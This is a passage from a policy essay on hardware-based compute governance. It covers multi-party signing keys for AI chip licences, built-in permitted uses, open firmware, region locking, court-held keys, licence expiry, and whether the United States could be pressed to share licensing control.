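Different decisions can require different numbers of signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every holder must approve a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the existing rules when the holders can't agree on new ones. With five holders, a single government could block a new restriction but couldn't shut everything down, because that would take three refusals. This is probably the best of the arrangements they discuss.

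The scheme has a loophole, because once all five governments had approved stricter rules, three of them could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in their own data centres. Chips could report which version they were running, but a government might explain missing reports by claiming that it had lost some of its chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and won't issue conflicting ones, but they leave the details to future research. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as "speculative" because it has no prototype and nobody has settled basic matters, such as what happens when a signatory doesn't answer.

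### Limits on what a key holder can do

The chip's design could also limit the power of any key holder, single or shared. Petrie and colleagues propose building a "bill of rights" into the chip, a set of uses that would remain permitted even if every holder refused to renew the chip's licence. Small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could run models that authorities had already approved as safe. A refusal would stop a company from training its next model, but a hospital could keep using its transcription system. That would greatly reduce the harm from a dispute or a coup. However, nobody could force owners to update these permissions, so a mistake in them would be almost impossible to fix.

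Publishing the firmware would help in a more limited way. Outsiders could check the code for a hidden stop command, which is why Petrie and Aarne want the whole flexHEG system to be open to inspection. But publication wouldn't restrain someone with a genuine key, because the chip would still be programmed to obey that key.

With region locking, whoever runs the landmark servers could shut down a particular company's chips by not responding to them. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips send requests anonymously, which could make it harder to single out a company, but they admit that the operator could refuse to respond to any chip that didn't identify itself. Allowing chips to use servers in several countries would protect companies better. Neither idea suits BIS, which needs to know exactly which chip is missing.

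Courts can order a regulator to renew a licence, but they can't sign one themselves. A country could change that by giving keys to a court, the regulator and the manufacturer, and letting any two of them renew a licence. A company that won its case could then get its licence even if the regulator defied the ruling, provided the manufacturer cooperated. Someone who wanted to idle the company's chips would have to control two of the three institutions. This would work only within one country, since a Malaysian company is unlikely to trust three American key holders much more than one.

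Expiry dates can also work in the owner's favour. A manufacturer could design a chip to stop needing a licence after, say, five years. By then it would no longer be among the best chips, and the key holder would lose control of it without a political fight. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related idea, a "ratchet" that lets rules become looser but never stricter. The manufacturer could achieve this by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom, but owners could then also skip security fixes.

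### Who could make the United States share a key?

No other government could force the United States to share a licensing key, although several could make it hard to refuse. Taiwan supplies the factories and the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines, so if they insisted on a share of the key, Washington couldn't easily get the chips built without them. But both countries depend heavily on American military protection, and the Dutch machines, made by ASML, contain American parts, so neither country is likely to try this alone.

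China has shown that outside pressure can change American export rules. In the autumn of 2025 it announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In the truce that followed, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Getting a rule suspended is much easier than getting a share in a permanent system, but the episode suggests that the United States will bargain over chip policy under enough pressure.

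A government that accepted a limit on its own chips would most likely want an equivalent limit on another country's. Washington might accept Chinese signatures on American chips if Beijing accepted American signatures on Huawei's. Each would then have some control over the other's most advanced AI work. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to demand a veto in any such system, and suggest that smaller countries could hold one key as a group. The Oxford researchers' count showed that most countries have no large AI data centres, so a joint key might be their only influence over the chips they rent.

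Timing is an obstacle to such a deal. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States may not need an international agreement while export controls preserve its lead. It would have more reason to share once that lead had shrunk, but by then China might be making enough of its own chips that a key to American ones would be worth much less.

Governments that want limits before technical checks are ready could start with inspections. Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centres can often take the place of those checks. Inspections cost more than checking digital signatures and reveal more than some owners would like, but they let a government count another country's chips without gaining the power to switch them off.
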